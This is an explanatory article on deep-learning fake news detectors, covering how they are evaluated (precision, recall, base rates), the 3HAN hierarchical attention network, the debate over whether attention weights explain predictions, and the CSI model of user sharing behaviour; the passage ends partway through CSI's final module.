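# Fake news detection with deep learning: hybrid and hierarchical models and how they are evaluated

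## What does a fake news detector decide, and how is it scored?

A fake news detector is a classifier, a program that sorts news items into false and true, or into unreliable and reliable. For each item, it returns a probability that the item is false or comes from an unreliable publisher. Interest in such programs rose sharply after the 2016 United States presidential election. According to *Fake News Detection on Social Media*, a 2017 survey by Shu, Sliva and colleagues, the most popular false stories of that campaign spread more widely on Facebook than the most popular mainstream ones. Fact-checking organisations such as PolitiFact and Snopes already judged stories by hand, but the work is slow and needs expertise, so they check only a small selection of what people publish. Researchers hoped that a program trained on such verdicts could cover the rest.

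People may be better at spotting fake news than early papers suggested. *CSI* (Ruchansky, Seo and Liu, 2017) cited a study whose respondents rated fake articles "somewhat" or "very" accurate 75% of the time. *Fake News Theories* (Cao, Metzger and Zafarani, 2026) cites recent meta-analyses in which people tell fake from real news fairly well, and bases the case for automation on the volume of news instead. On that view, a detector is useful if it sorts a very large number of articles so that a careful reader knows where to start, even if it judges them no better than the reader would.

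### What goes in and what comes out

In their survey, Shu and colleagues define the task formally. An article has a publisher and content, which includes a headline, body text and perhaps images. It may also have a record of engagements, each of which is one act by one user at one time, such as a tweet that shares the article. The task is to find a function F such that F(a) = 1 if article a is fake and F(a) = 0 otherwise.

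Few detectors use everything in this definition. 3HAN, a 2017 network (Singhania, Fernandez and Rao, 2023), uses only an article's headline and body. CSI, the model of Ruchansky, Seo and Liu, uses the engagements with an article (who shared it, when, and what they wrote when sharing it) but not its body text.

In practice, the detector outputs a number between 0 and 1, and a chosen threshold, usually 0.5, separates fake items from true ones. Papers differ on which end of the scale means fake. CSI codes a false article as 1, while Cao and colleagues code a true one as 1. Readers comparing precision across papers should check the coding, because precision on fake articles differs from precision on true articles.

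The number comes out of supervised learning, for which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, give the general recipe. Researchers collect items with known labels, run each one through the model, and measure the error with a loss function. Both 3HAN and CSI use the cross-entropy loss. For an item with label L (1 for fake) and predicted probability p, it equals

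−[L log p + (1 − L) log(1 − p)].

A fake article has a loss of 0.11 if the model gives it a probability of p = 0.9 of being fake, and 2.30 if p = 0.1. Gradient descent then shifts every weight in the model slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times over the training items. The labels are the model's only connection to the truth in this procedure, so it learns to predict whatever they record, whether that is a fact-checker's verdict on one claim or a website's bad reputation.

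The labels record different things because researchers do not agree on what "fake" means. Ruchansky and colleagues try to detect fabricated news content. Singhania and colleagues borrow a definition from The New York Times, a "made up story with the intention to deceive", which requires intent as well as falsehood. Shu and colleagues require an article to be "intentionally and verifiably false", which excludes satire, conspiracy theories that are hard to check, and honest mistakes. A satirical column with an invented quotation could therefore count as fake in one paper and not in another.

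Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, use "unreliable news" instead of "fake news" for anything unverifiable or misleading, malicious or not, because they do not try to establish what an author intended. This caution seems right, since the intent and editorial process behind a social media post are mostly hidden. *Fake News Detection via Wisdom of Synthetic & Representative Crowds* (2024) raises this objection to definitions that depend on them. 3HAN's definition depends on intent, but each of its 41,304 articles was given the label of the website that published it, and nobody assessed the intent behind each article.

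### What a detector has to go on

Ruchansky and colleagues sort the available clues into the text of an article, the response it gets from readers, and its source. By "source" they mainly mean the users who promote the article, though elsewhere the word usually means the publisher. Detectors can also use outside evidence, such as reference works, databases, official records and other reports on the same event. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) similarly divides approaches into those that use content, external evidence, and patterns of spread.

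A detector can use a story's text as soon as the story appears. Data on how people respond to the story and who spreads it exist only after people have shared it, which is late if the aim is to stop the sharing, and researchers often cannot get these data. Cao and colleagues reviewed theories about how false news moves through networks but had to leave them out of their experiments because the benchmark datasets contained no data on how stories spread. Outside facts are the most direct evidence of whether a claim is true, but, as Shu and colleagues note, fake news tends to concern events that are still unfolding, and knowledge bases may not cover them yet.

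Text is the easiest evidence to obtain, but wording alone can't establish whether a claim is true. The sentences "The ministry closed 14 clinics last year" and "The ministry closed 40 clinics last year" have the same vocabulary, grammar and tone, but at most one is right. A model trained only on wording can't determine which, if either, is correct without outside information such as a list of closed clinics. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, an audit of a popular fake news dataset, Verma (2026) argues more generally that the form of a text is not enough to determine its factual accuracy. False stories can also cite true evidence in the wrong context.

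Real datasets also contain articles whose labels no reader could work out from the text. Zhou and colleagues show a 2018 Daily Mail report that the failed Senate candidate Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen. It is labeled "unreliable" because the site is, although outlets with high reliability ratings, including the BBC, ran very similar stories the same day. Another article collects celebrities' reactions to a truck attack in New York and pairs each with the tweet it came from. It is also labeled "unreliable", and Zhou and colleagues suspect that a faulty search step matched the wrong article to a fact-checker's verdict.

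Wording is still useful. People who invent stories for clicks or votes tend to write differently from wire reporters, and Cao and colleagues list many differences that psychology and communication research would predict, including more intense and more negative language, more repetition, simpler sentences, and fewer quotations and links. These are tendencies over many articles, so a detector that learns them can do much better than chance without having any information about whether a particular claim is true. It misses a false story written in wire-service style and flags a true one written in excitable language.

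### The parts of the networks

The neural detectors of 2017 consist of a few standard parts. A network works on numbers, so it first converts each word into a word embedding, a list of numbers (100 in 3HAN). Earlier training gives words with similar uses similar lists.

A recurrent network then goes through the words one at a time and carries a running summary, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, write the step as

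hₜ = g(U hₜ₋₁ + W xₜ),

where xₜ is the current word's embedding, hₜ₋₁ is the previous summary, U and W are weights that training sets, and g is a function that bends the result so that the network can represent more than weighted sums. The last hidden state can stand for the whole text. A bidirectional network adds a second pass from the end to the beginning and joins the two summaries at each word, so that a word's representation reflects what follows it as well as what precedes it.

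Plain recurrent networks are poor at holding on to distant words. During training the error signal has to travel back through every step, and repeated multiplication on the way often shrinks it to almost nothing. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which CSI uses, deals with this by adding a separate memory vector and three gates. A gate is a set of values between 0 and 1 that multiplies a vector, so that some entries pass and others vanish; the three control what leaves the memory, what enters it and what goes on to the next step. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) in 3HAN is a slimmer variant with two gates and no separate memory. Its central line is

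hₜ = (1 − zₜ) hₜ₋₁ + zₜ h̃ₜ.

Where the gate zₜ is near 0 the old summary survives, and where it is near 1 the new candidate h̃ₜ replaces it.

Attention is an alternative to relying on the last state. The network gives every word a score, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the word vectors. If three words have scores of 2, 0 and 0, the first gets a weight of about 0.79 and the others about 0.11 each. Training adjusts the scoring rule, so words that help predict the label get more weight.

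Transformers, the design behind current language models, replace recurrence with attention. Each layer updates every word's vector using the vectors of the other words. The main practical advantage of transformers is pretraining, in which developers train the network on a huge body of unlabelled text. A researcher can then fine-tune it by training it briefly on labelled examples of the task. Verma fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small transformer with roughly 66 million weights, in two passes over the training articles. By comparison, CSI has about 52,000 weights.

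Researchers divide the labelled items into a training set, a validation set and a test set. They fit the network's weights on the training set, use the validation set to compare settings and choose which version to keep, and leave the test set alone until the end, when they use it to calculate the score they report. The proportions vary. Ruchansky and colleagues used 80% of their data for training, 5% for tuning and 15% for testing, while Singhania and colleagues trained on only 20% and tested on 70%. The most common method is to split the items at random. The test score then applies to new items from the same pool, with the same publishers and topics.

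### From verdicts to scores

Suppose a test set holds ten articles, four of them fake. A detector ranks them from most to least suspicious, and the true labels down that ranking are fake, fake, real, fake, real, fake, real, real, real, real. The threshold falls after the fifth article, so the detector flags five. Setting its verdicts against the labels gives a confusion matrix:

| | Flagged as fake | Passed as real |
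|---|---|---|
| Actually fake | 3 true positives | 1 false negative |
| Actually real | 2 false positives | 4 true negatives |

Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts, here 7 of 10. Precision is the share of flagged articles that are fake, 3 of 5 or 0.60. Recall is the share of fake articles that are flagged, 3 of 4 or 0.75. The false positive rate is the share of real articles that are wrongly flagged, 2 of 6 or 0.33. Precision and recall track different harms, because a false positive can suppress a legitimate article and a false negative can let a fake one through.

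F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR/(P + R), which lies closer to the lower of the two. In the example it is 0.67, only about 0.1 higher than the 0.57 a detector would get by flagging all ten articles, which gives precision 0.40 and recall 1.

All of these figures change when the threshold moves, whereas ROC-AUC and average precision depend only on the ranking. ROC-AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold is lowered. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen fake article ranks above a randomly chosen real one. Four fake and six real articles make 24 pairs, and the fake article ranks higher in 21 of them, so the ROC-AUC is 0.875. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average. Average precision is the mean of the precision at each fake article in the ranking (1/1, 2/2, 3/4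 and 4/6), which is 0.85. In a large test set, a random ranking has an average precision roughly equal to the share of fakes in the data.

Verma's best linear model, a simple word-counting classifier, flagged 3,536 of the 3,580 fake articles in its test set and wrongly flagged 24 of the 4,186 real ones. On this test set, which was 46% fake, it had a precision of 0.993, a recall of 0.988 and a ROC-AUC of 0.9995.

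### The same detector on rarer fakes

That 46% matters more than it may seem to. The share of items that are actually fake in the data a detector runs on is the base rate, and most research datasets set it near one half because balanced classes are convenient for training. Real streams of news and posts have a much lower one. Take a detector that catches 95% of fake items and wrongly flags 5% of real ones, and run it on 10,000 items at three different base rates:

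| Base rate | Fake items | Fakes caught | Real items wrongly flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 95% | 0.95 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 950 | 450 | 68% | 0.79 |
| 1% | 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% | 0.28 |

The detector is identical in every row. Its recall is 95% throughout, and so is its accuracy. What changes is the number of real items available for it to get wrong. With base rate π, recall r and false positive rate f,

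precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f),

and as π shrinks the second term in the denominator takes over. At a base rate of 1%, about five flags in six land on genuine items. To get precision back to 95% there without losing recall, the detector would have to flag wrongly only about one real item in 2,000, a false positive rate some hundred times lower than the 5% it started with.

Accuracy is misleading when fakes are rare. If 1% of items are fake, a program that flags nothing is 99% accurate. ROC-AUC does not depend on the proportion of fakes, so it is useful for comparing models but not for predicting how many false alarms a moderator will face. Average precision does fall as fakes become rarer.

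The best recent measurement of real base rates comes from Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*. In October 2025, the non-profit and its partners drew random samples of posts on six platforms in France, Spain, Poland and Slovakia, weighted them by how many people had seen them, and gave them to professional fact-checkers. False or misleading posts made up 1% of the sample on LinkedIn, 8% on Instagram, 11% on X, 12% on YouTube, 15% on Facebook and 25% on TikTok. At these rates, the 95% detector would reach a precision of about 16% on LinkedIn, 70% on X and 86% on TikTok. The samples contain posts rather than news articles and cover only selected public-interest topics, such as health and the war in Ukraine. Across a whole feed, both the rates and the detector's precision would presumably be lower.

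Verma's experiments produced a result close to the middle row of the table. Verma trained the same kind of linear model on some topics and tested it on others, with only 12% fakes in the test set. Precision dropped from 0.993 to 0.701, while recall held at 0.95. Those figures imply that the model wrongly flagged about 5.5% of the real articles, up from 0.6%, so it did do worse on the new topics. But if 46% of the articles had been fake, as before, the same error rates would still have given a precision of about 0.94, so most of the drop came from the scarcity of fakes.

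## How does a hierarchical attention network read an article?

The word-counting classifier that did so well on Verma's first test set ignores word order. Neural detectors keep the order, but the last step of the network needs a list of numbers of fixed length, and articles run from a paragraph to several thousand words. To produce this list, a hierarchical attention network (HAN) combines the word vectors of each sentence into one sentence vector, then combines the sentence vectors into one vector for the document. At both stages, it gives some vectors more weight than others.

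In *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016) designed the HAN to predict the ratings of Yelp and IMDB reviews and the topics of Yahoo Answers questions. They argued that a word's importance depends on its context, so the network should compute the word's weight anew in each text. For example, the trained network mostly gave "good" a low weight in one-star Yelp reviews, where people use it about a minor point or after "not", and the weights rose with the rating. The pattern was reversed for "bad".

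The attention weights added only a little accuracy. On the 2015 Yelp reviews, with five possible ratings, a plain LSTM got 58.2% right, a hierarchical network that averages its vectors got 69.9%, and the full HAN got 71.0%. Across all six datasets, attention was 0.6 to 1.6 points more accurate than averaging. The larger gap between the LSTM and the averaging network is weaker evidence for the value of the sentence-by-sentence structure, because Yang and colleagues took the LSTM figure from an earlier paper. For *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) trained both a HAN and a flat network with a single layer of attention over all the words of a document. The flat network stayed within 1.2 points of the HAN on four datasets and beat it on one of them. The hierarchy probably matters less than the 2016 comparison suggested.

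### The three levels of 3HAN

3HAN keeps both of these stages and adds a third for the headline. Singhania and colleagues gave the headline its own stage because people checking an article notice it first, it summarises the body, and how well it matches the body may be a clue to whether the article is fake. A network that treats the headline as the first few words of the text can't make special use of these properties.

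The word embeddings come from GloVe, a public pretrained collection, and training adjusts them further. The network takes a fixed amount of text, so Singhania and colleagues cut or padded every sentence to 32 words and every article to 21 sentences.

A bidirectional GRU then goes through each sentence and produces hᵢⱼ, a vector of 100 numbers for word j of sentence i, 50 from each direction. The attention step turns these vectors into a single sentence vector sᵢ:

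uᵢⱼ = tanh(W₁hᵢⱼ + b₁)

αᵢⱼ = exp(uᵢⱼ · q₁) / Σₖ exp(uᵢₖ · q₁)

sᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hᵢⱼ

In the first line, W₁ and b₁ are weights learned in training, and tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. The second line compares the result with the relevance vector q₁, which is also learned in training and is the same for every sentence of every article. Yang and colleagues describe it as a fixed query, "what is the informative word". The closer the match, the higher the word's raw score, and the exponentials turn the scores into weights. If q₁ consisted of zeros, all words would score 0 and get equal weights, so the network would simply average them.

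Take the three-word sentence "Senator secretly resigned" and suppose that "secretly" has a raw score of 2, "resigned" 1 and "senator" 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing by this sum gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the word vectors had only two numbers each, say (0.9, 0.1) for "secretly", (0.4, 0.6) for "resigned" and (−0.2, 0.3) for "senator", the sentence vector would be

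0.67 × (0.9, 0.1) + 0.24 × (0.4, 0.6) + 0.09 × (−0.2, 0.3) ≈ (0.68, 0.24).

A plain average would give (0.37, 0.33). Attention has moved the sentence vector towards the vector for "secretly", and if this lowers the error on the training articles, gradient descent will strengthen the effect.

The second level repeats the procedure with sentences in place of words. Two GRUs process the sentence vectors, one forward and one backward, so that each sentence's new vector includes information from the sentences around it. The model then uses a second relevance vector, q₂, to compute a weight αᵢ for each sentence. The body vector is the sum of the new sentence vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

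At the third level, the headline comes in word by word. The body vector has 100 numbers, the same as a word embedding, so 3HAN can simply put it at the end of the headline as if it were one more word. A last pair of GRUs runs over this sequence. The backward one starts at the body vector and moves through the headline from its last word to its first, and by this route information about the body reaches every headline word. A third relevance vector, q₃, gives each position a weight, and the weighted sum is what Singhania and colleagues call the news vector, v. The output is

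z = sigmoid(W₄ · v + b₄),

where the sigmoid function maps any number to a probability: 0 becomes 0.5 and 3 becomes about 0.95.

Singhania and colleagues describe the GRU vectors at the three levels as capturing the context of words, the coherence of sentences and the stance of the headline towards the body, but these descriptions reflect what they hoped the vectors would hold. The network is trained only to predict the article's label, so it learns about stance only as far as stance helps with that prediction.

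One known weakness of the HAN is that word attention within a sentence ignores the other sentences, so a phrase that the previous sentence has made irrelevant can still get a high weight. *Bidirectional Context-Aware Hierarchical Attention Network for Document Understanding* (Remy, Tixier and Vazirgiannis, 2019) lets the sentence encoder use the preceding and following sentences as context. This version beat the HAN on all three of the paper's sentiment and topic datasets, with only a modest increase in computing time. Another known weakness is in the word vectors. *HACK*, a later hierarchical model for fake news, points out that GloVe has one vector per word regardless of context, so the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that failed start with the same vector. The GRUs can partly correct this, because they mix in information from the neighbouring words.

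### Training on headlines first

Singhania and colleagues also tried pre-training part of 3HAN. If headlines are as telling as they believed, a network should be able to classify an article from its headline alone. So they first trained only the lowest level, the word GRUs and word attention, on headlines, each with the label of its article. They then used the resulting weights as the starting point for training the whole network. Networks normally start from random weights, but here the word level, which is farthest from the final error, had already learned some associations between words and labels.

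### What 3HAN scored

Fact-checkers had judged too few individual articles to train a deep network, so Singhania and colleagues gave each article the label of its website. They took 20,372 articles from 19 sites that PolitiFact had listed as fake and 20,932 from 9 sites on a Forbes list of popular genuine outlets. To keep the subjects of the two sets similar, they chose genuine articles from January 2016 to June 2017 in fixed proportions: 65% on the US elections and politics, 15% each on world and regional news, and 5% on entertainment. Otherwise, a detector might have learned only to associate politics with fake sites.

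The neural models were trained on 20% of the articles, validated on 10% and tested on the other 70%. The word-count models had no validation set and were trained on 30%. The last column below converts each model's accuracy into a number of errors on the roughly 28,900 test articles.

| Model | Accuracy | Mistakes (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Always the more common training label | 49.42% | 14,620 |
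| Support vector machine on word pairs | 83.12% | 4,880 |
| Word counts | 90.21% | 2,830 |
| Counts of phrases up to five words | 91.41% | 2,480 |
| Word counts, common words discounted | 91.92% | 2,340 |
| Phrase counts, common phrases discounted | 92.47% | 2,180 |
| 3HAN | 96.24% | 1,090 |
| 3HAN with headline pre-training | 96.77% | 930 |

3HAN makes half as many mistakes as the best word-count model. It also does better than a HAN without the headline level and than versions that replace attention with averaging or with taking the largest value in each position. Pre-training raises accuracy by about half a percentage point, or some 150 articles. Singhania and colleagues report one figure for each version, so it is hard to know how much of that gain would remain with a different random initialization.

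In the word-count rows, a model with no information about word order, sentences or meaning classifies nine articles in ten correctly. Singhania and colleagues conclude that vocabulary itself distinguishes fake from true news. That is certainly so on their data, but the labels describe websites, and the words that separate 19 sites from 9 others could be sensational adjectives or a site's stock phrases and favourite names. Either would help a model score well on a test set drawn from the same 28 sites.

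Length could be another clue. Fake articles averaged 16.4 sentences and genuine ones 27.6. With the limit at 21 sentences, a typical fake article is padded with several blank sentences, while a typical genuine one loses its last few. A network could learn a good deal from this padding alone.

Singhania and colleagues also found that accuracy hardly improved when they included more sentences from each article. They attributed this to the inverted pyramid, the newspaper practice of putting the most important information first. The result fits equally well with a simpler explanation, that whatever distinguishes the two groups of sites appears in the first few lines.

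### Variants

Most later versions differ in how they treat the headline. Duppada (2018), in *"Attention" for Detecting Unreliable News in the Information Age*, compared three approaches on a much larger collection, the Unreliable News Data 2017, which has about 130,000 training and 139,000 test articles. Here too the labels come from a list of unreliable media outlets, and 28% of the test articles are labelled unreliable. The first network is a HAN that treats the headline as an ordinary sentence of the article. The second turns the headline into a single vector and uses attention to weight it against the body vector. The third is 3HAN, which processes the headline word by word. The F1 scores below are calculated from the precision and recall that Duppada reports.

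| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline as an ordinary sentence | 0.742 | 0.780 | 0.76 | 0.944 |
| Headline vector beside body vector | 0.826 | 0.753 | 0.79 | 0.933 |
| 3HAN | 0.876 | 0.692 | 0.77 | 0.931 |
| Discounted word counts | 0.908 | 0.535 | 0.67 | 0.898 |

The network with no special treatment of the headline ranks articles best, and the second network has the highest F1, both by small margins. 3HAN has higher precision but lower recall, which a stricter threshold would also produce. The case for a separate headline level therefore looks weak on this dataset. All three networks clearly beat the word counts. 3HAN's figures imply an accuracy of about 89%, well below the 96% it reached on 28 sites, even though a program that calls every article reliable would score 72% here.

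In Duppada's word-count experiments, a classifier that used only the headline had a precision of 0.866 but a recall of 0.279, which suggests that only a minority of headlines reveal that a site is unreliable. Headline pre-training therefore looks like a modest help at best, and the half-point gain in Singhania and colleagues' results suggests the same.

Other designers extended the hierarchy beyond the article. In *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection*, Mohseni, Yang and colleagues (2020) took 4,638 headlines with verdicts from Snopes and used Google to collect up to 16 related web articles for each. They then trained a hierarchical network with attention over sentences and then over articles. It classified 76% of the test headlines correctly, 20 points below 3HAN's score. The labels here concern single stories, but the task also differs from 3HAN's in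 other ways, including much noisier text.

*Emulating Reader Behaviors for Fake News Detection* (Yin, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes Ember, a model that processes four parts of a social media news item separately: headline, images, comments and body. The body goes through word GRUs, word attention and sentence GRUs, much as in 3HAN. Ember uses an LSTM instead of a GRU for the headline, which packs more into fewer words, and skips the word-level GRU for the comments, which are short. For images, it combines features of the picture with those of a second version processed to make spliced-in regions stand out. Further modules then compare all six pairs of parts, and a final module combines the comparisons in the order in which, according to Yin and colleagues, people usually take in a post: headline, image, comments, body. The underlying assumption is that the parts of a genuine story support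 one another. dEFEND, a 2019 detector, applied a similar idea to only the article's sentences and the comments on them.

### Can a fact-checker use the weights?

Singhania and colleagues argue that 3HAN is interpretable as well as accurate. They contrast it with black-box neural models because its attention weights can be drawn as a heatmap over the article. They suggest that a human fact-checker could start with the sentences that have the highest weights.

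Their evidence is one article, headlined "Trump Defies Left with Brilliant Move - You Will Cheer". The network gave its highest weight, 0.287, to a sentence that falsely claims Canada "levies a 12 percent penalty on immigrant money". That is about six times the weight each of the article's 21 sentences would get if all were weighted equally.

The network had no information about what Canada levies, and its training data did not mark which sentences were false, since every sentence shared the label of the website. The high weight must therefore come from the wording, perhaps from the words "refugee" and "immigrant" in the sentence. One chosen article can't show that false sentences generally get high weights. Testing this would require articles whose sentences fact-checkers had judged one by one, to compare how often the top-weighted sentence was false with how often a randomly picked sentence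 was. Singhania and colleagues did not do this.

Duppada's heatmap of an article about the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing suggests what the result might look like. The word "Breaking!" has the highest weight, 0.416. The rest of the headline, about what the bomber has in common with "ISLAMIC Terrorists", comes second with 0.207. A sentence that cites CBS and reports two explosions and a weapon full of nails gets 0.059. Duppada takes this as a sign that the network has learned to spot flashy language. That seems right, but such language doesn't give a fact-checker a specific claim to check.

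A more basic doubt is whether the weights show what produced the verdict at all. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, examined this for a bidirectional LSTM with one attention layer, a close relative of 3HAN's word level, on tasks such as classifying film reviews, news topics and medical records. They first compared the attention weights with other measures of a word's importance, including how much deleting the word changes the prediction. If attention explains the prediction, these measures should rank the words in roughly the same order. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical order, the average agreement between attention and a gradient-based measure ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset.

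They then changed the attention weights while leaving the rest of the network alone. Randomly shuffling the weights among the words often barely changed the output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01 of its old value, and they found some for many texts. In one hostile film review, the original weights fell heavily on "waste" and an alternative set emphasized "was", but the predicted score was 0.01 in both cases. The second heatmap would suggest a different and implausible explanation for the same prediction.

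The likely cause is the recurrent layer. After a GRU or LSTM has processed a text, the vector at each position contains information from all the others, so moving weight from one position to another may change little. Jain and Wallace found much better agreement, from 0.48 to 0.84, when they replaced the LSTM with a simple layer that processes each word separately. 3HAN uses recurrent layers, and its sentence GRUs had already mixed information from neighbouring sentences into the vector that received the weight of 0.287, but the heatmap colours only sentence five.

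Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied a few months later in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the network that computes them and had searched for new weights for each text separately. An average film review has about 179 words and the model outputs only one number, so it is no surprise that other weights can produce the same output. Jain and Wallace had not shown that a single trained network would produce such weights across texts. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention may offer one explanation among several, so finding a second doesn't refute the first.

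Their tests are more useful than the argument, since anyone with an attention model can run them. The first sets all the attention weights equal and retrains the model. On two news-topic datasets, F1 barely fell, from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. They commented that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The loss was larger on the medical records, where F1 for diabetes fell from 0.775 to 0.706. 3HAN scored higher than its own averaging variant, so it passes a version of this test.

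Another test gives the LSTM's attention weights to a much simpler network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, this network reached an F1 of 0.905 with the LSTM's weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, and 0.863 with equal weights. So the LSTM's weights carry information about which words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained a second full network to make the same predictions with attention weights as different as possible. They succeeded, though the weights differed less than in Jain and Wallace's search. With the second network's weights, the simple network's F1 on film reviews fell to 0.700.

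Both sides have a point, and they are partly answering different questions. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which describes how the model reached its output. Their results support using attention weights as plausible explanations but leave the weights' faithfulness in doubt. Wiegreffe and Pinter also say that the existence of rival weights should concern anyone looking for one true explanation. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), a mathematical study of the subject, notes that both papers rely mainly on experiments, and cites a 2022 overview according to which the answer depends heavily on the task.

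The most direct evidence about 3HAN's attention weights comes from Serrano and Smith, who tested the HAN itself at the level of whole sentences. They removed the sentence with the highest weight, rescaled the other weights to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. On each of four datasets, it stayed the same for more than 84% of the documents, although most of these documents had fewer than twenty sentences. Removing the top sentence usually affected the output more than removing a random one, so the weights are not arbitrary. But when they removed items one after another until the decision flipped, following a ranking based on gradients often took fewer removals than following the ranking by attention weight.

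Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence for a class is often spread over the document. For example, a question about sports may mention sports in several sentences. This is probably even more true of labels assigned to whole websites. If a site's style runs through everything it publishes, deleting any one sentence should make little difference to the prediction, and the highest-weighted sentence in the heatmap is just one example of that style.

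A fact-checker, however, wants a pointer to the claims most likely to be false. A heatmap could be perfectly faithful to the network and still be useless for that, as "Breaking!" shows. Mohseni and colleagues tested whether heatmaps help people in practice, using a fake news assistant. Participants worked through a queue of news stories and could share each one as true, report it as fake or skip it. One group had no assistant, a second saw its prediction and confidence, and three more groups also saw explanations. One of these explanations was a heatmap of keywords drawn from attention weights.

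The explanations did not improve how well participants did the task, but they did help people understand more accurately how the assistant worked and adjust their trust when its reasoning looked nonsensical. This is useful, especially because the assistant was right only about 74% of the time. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022), a broader human study, compared attention with other explanation methods by how well they improved people's understanding of a model, and concluded that attention cannot serve as an explanation.

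Mohseni and colleagues built their assistant for the general public. Professional fact-checkers might find a heatmap more useful than the public does, or they might find it distracting. To find out, researchers would have to give fact-checkers articles with and without the highlighting and measure how long they take to find the false claim. Preferably, a third group would get articles with randomly chosen sentences highlighted.

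## How does CSI combine an article's text with its readers' behaviour?

CSI classifies a story using the posts that share it, whereas 3HAN uses the story's wording. The article's own words enter CSI only when a post repeats them, which happens often. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found in *Call Attention to Rumors* (2017) that more than 80% of users in nearly the same data reposted a story with only a very short comment.

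CSI has three modules, called Capture, Score and Integrate. Capture turns the stream of posts about an article into a vector. Score gives every user a number between 0 and 1, which Ruchansky and colleagues interpret as how suspicious the user is. Integrate joins the vector to the average score of the people who shared the article and returns the probability that the article is fake. CSI doesn't need the network of who follows whom or hand-made features such as the number of likes.

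### Capture

An article in the Twitter data has about 600 posts on average, and a few have tens of thousands. Feeding them to an LSTM one at a time would be slow, so CSI divides time into hours and gives the LSTM one input for each hour that contains at least one post:

xₜ = (η, Δt, x_u, x_τ)

Here η is the number of posts in that hour and Δt is the time since the previous hour with any posts. x_u is the average of the feature vectors of the users who posted, and x_τ represents the text of their posts. x_τ comes from doc2vec, which learns a vector for a passage by using it to predict the passage's words.

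Suppose 40 people share a story between 9 and 10 a.m., 25 share it in the next hour, and nobody else does until three people post between 3 and 4 p.m. The LSTM receives three inputs, with η = 40, 25 and 3. The gap Δt is one hour for the second input and five for the third. A story that spreads quickly and then stops therefore produces a different sequence from one that people share steadily for weeks, even if the total number of posts is the same.

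On Twitter, xₜ has 122 numbers, of which 20 describe the users and 100 the text. On Weibo, the Chinese microblog service, it has 112, because 10 numbers describe the users. A count of posts and a text vector are on very different scales, so a small layer first converts them into a common vector of 100 numbers:

x̃ₜ = tanh(W_a xₜ + b_a)

The LSTM then processes the hours in order, and its gated memory lets a burst of posts in the first hours still affect the result hundreds of steps later. After the last hour T, one more layer converts the hidden state h_T into the vector for article j:

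vⱼ = tanh(W_r h_T + b_r)

### Score

The Score module starts from a graph that links two users if they have both shared at least one of the same articles. The weight of the link is the number of articles they have both shared. In the graph's matrix, which has one row and one column per user, a group of accounts that all share the same stories appears as a block of high numbers.

The Twitter matrix has 233,719 rows, far too many for a small network to use directly. CSI compresses it with singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by how much of the matrix each accounts for. CSI keeps the first 50, so each user i gets a vector yᵢ of 50 numbers that measure how strongly the user's row follows each pattern.

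No label enters this calculation. Two people who read the same newspaper every morning come out as similar to each other, and so do two accounts that somebody pays to spread the same hoaxes. Labels start to matter in the next step, where trained weights turn the features into a new vector ỹᵢ and then into a score:

ỹᵢ = tanh(W_u yᵢ + b_u)

sᵢ = sigmoid(w_s · ỹᵢ + b_s)

A small case shows how this works. Users A and B both share articles 1, 2 and 3, and user C shares articles 1 and 4. Their co-sharing matrix is:

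| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Ruchansky and colleagues do not specify the diagonal; in this example it holds the number of articles each user shared. The strongest pattern in this matrix gives A and B a value of 0.67 each and C a value of 0.30, so the compression groups A and B together and separates them from C. A and B would get identical scores from these four articles alone, but their links to thousands of other users in the full graph would differ a little. So suppose training ends with scores of 0.9 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.1 for C.

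Capture also uses features of users, the averaged vector x_u, and these come from a slightly different matrix. It has a row for each user and a column for each article, with a 1 where the user shared the article. Call this matrix B. The two sets of features are closely related, because the co-sharing matrix G is B multiplied by its own transpose. If the SVD of B is UΣVᵀ, then

G = BBᵀ = UΣ²Uᵀ.

With the diagonal filled in as above, both decompositions have exactly the same patterns across users (the columns of U), and only the strengths of those patterns differ. The 20 numbers per Twitter user in Capture therefore describe the same patterns as the first 20 of the 50 in Score. Capture can represent which kinds of users shared the article in each hour, while Score pools everyone who ever shared it.

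### Integrate

For each article, CSI picks out the users who engaged with it and averages their scores. Call the average pⱼ. In the small case, all three users shared article 1, so p₁ = (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.1)/3 = 0.6. Only A and B shared articles 2 and 3, so p₂ = p₃ = 0.85. CSI attaches this single number to the end of Capture's vector and passes the result, cⱼ = (vⱼ, pⱼ), through a last layer:

L̂ⱼ = sigmoid(w_c · cⱼ + b_c)

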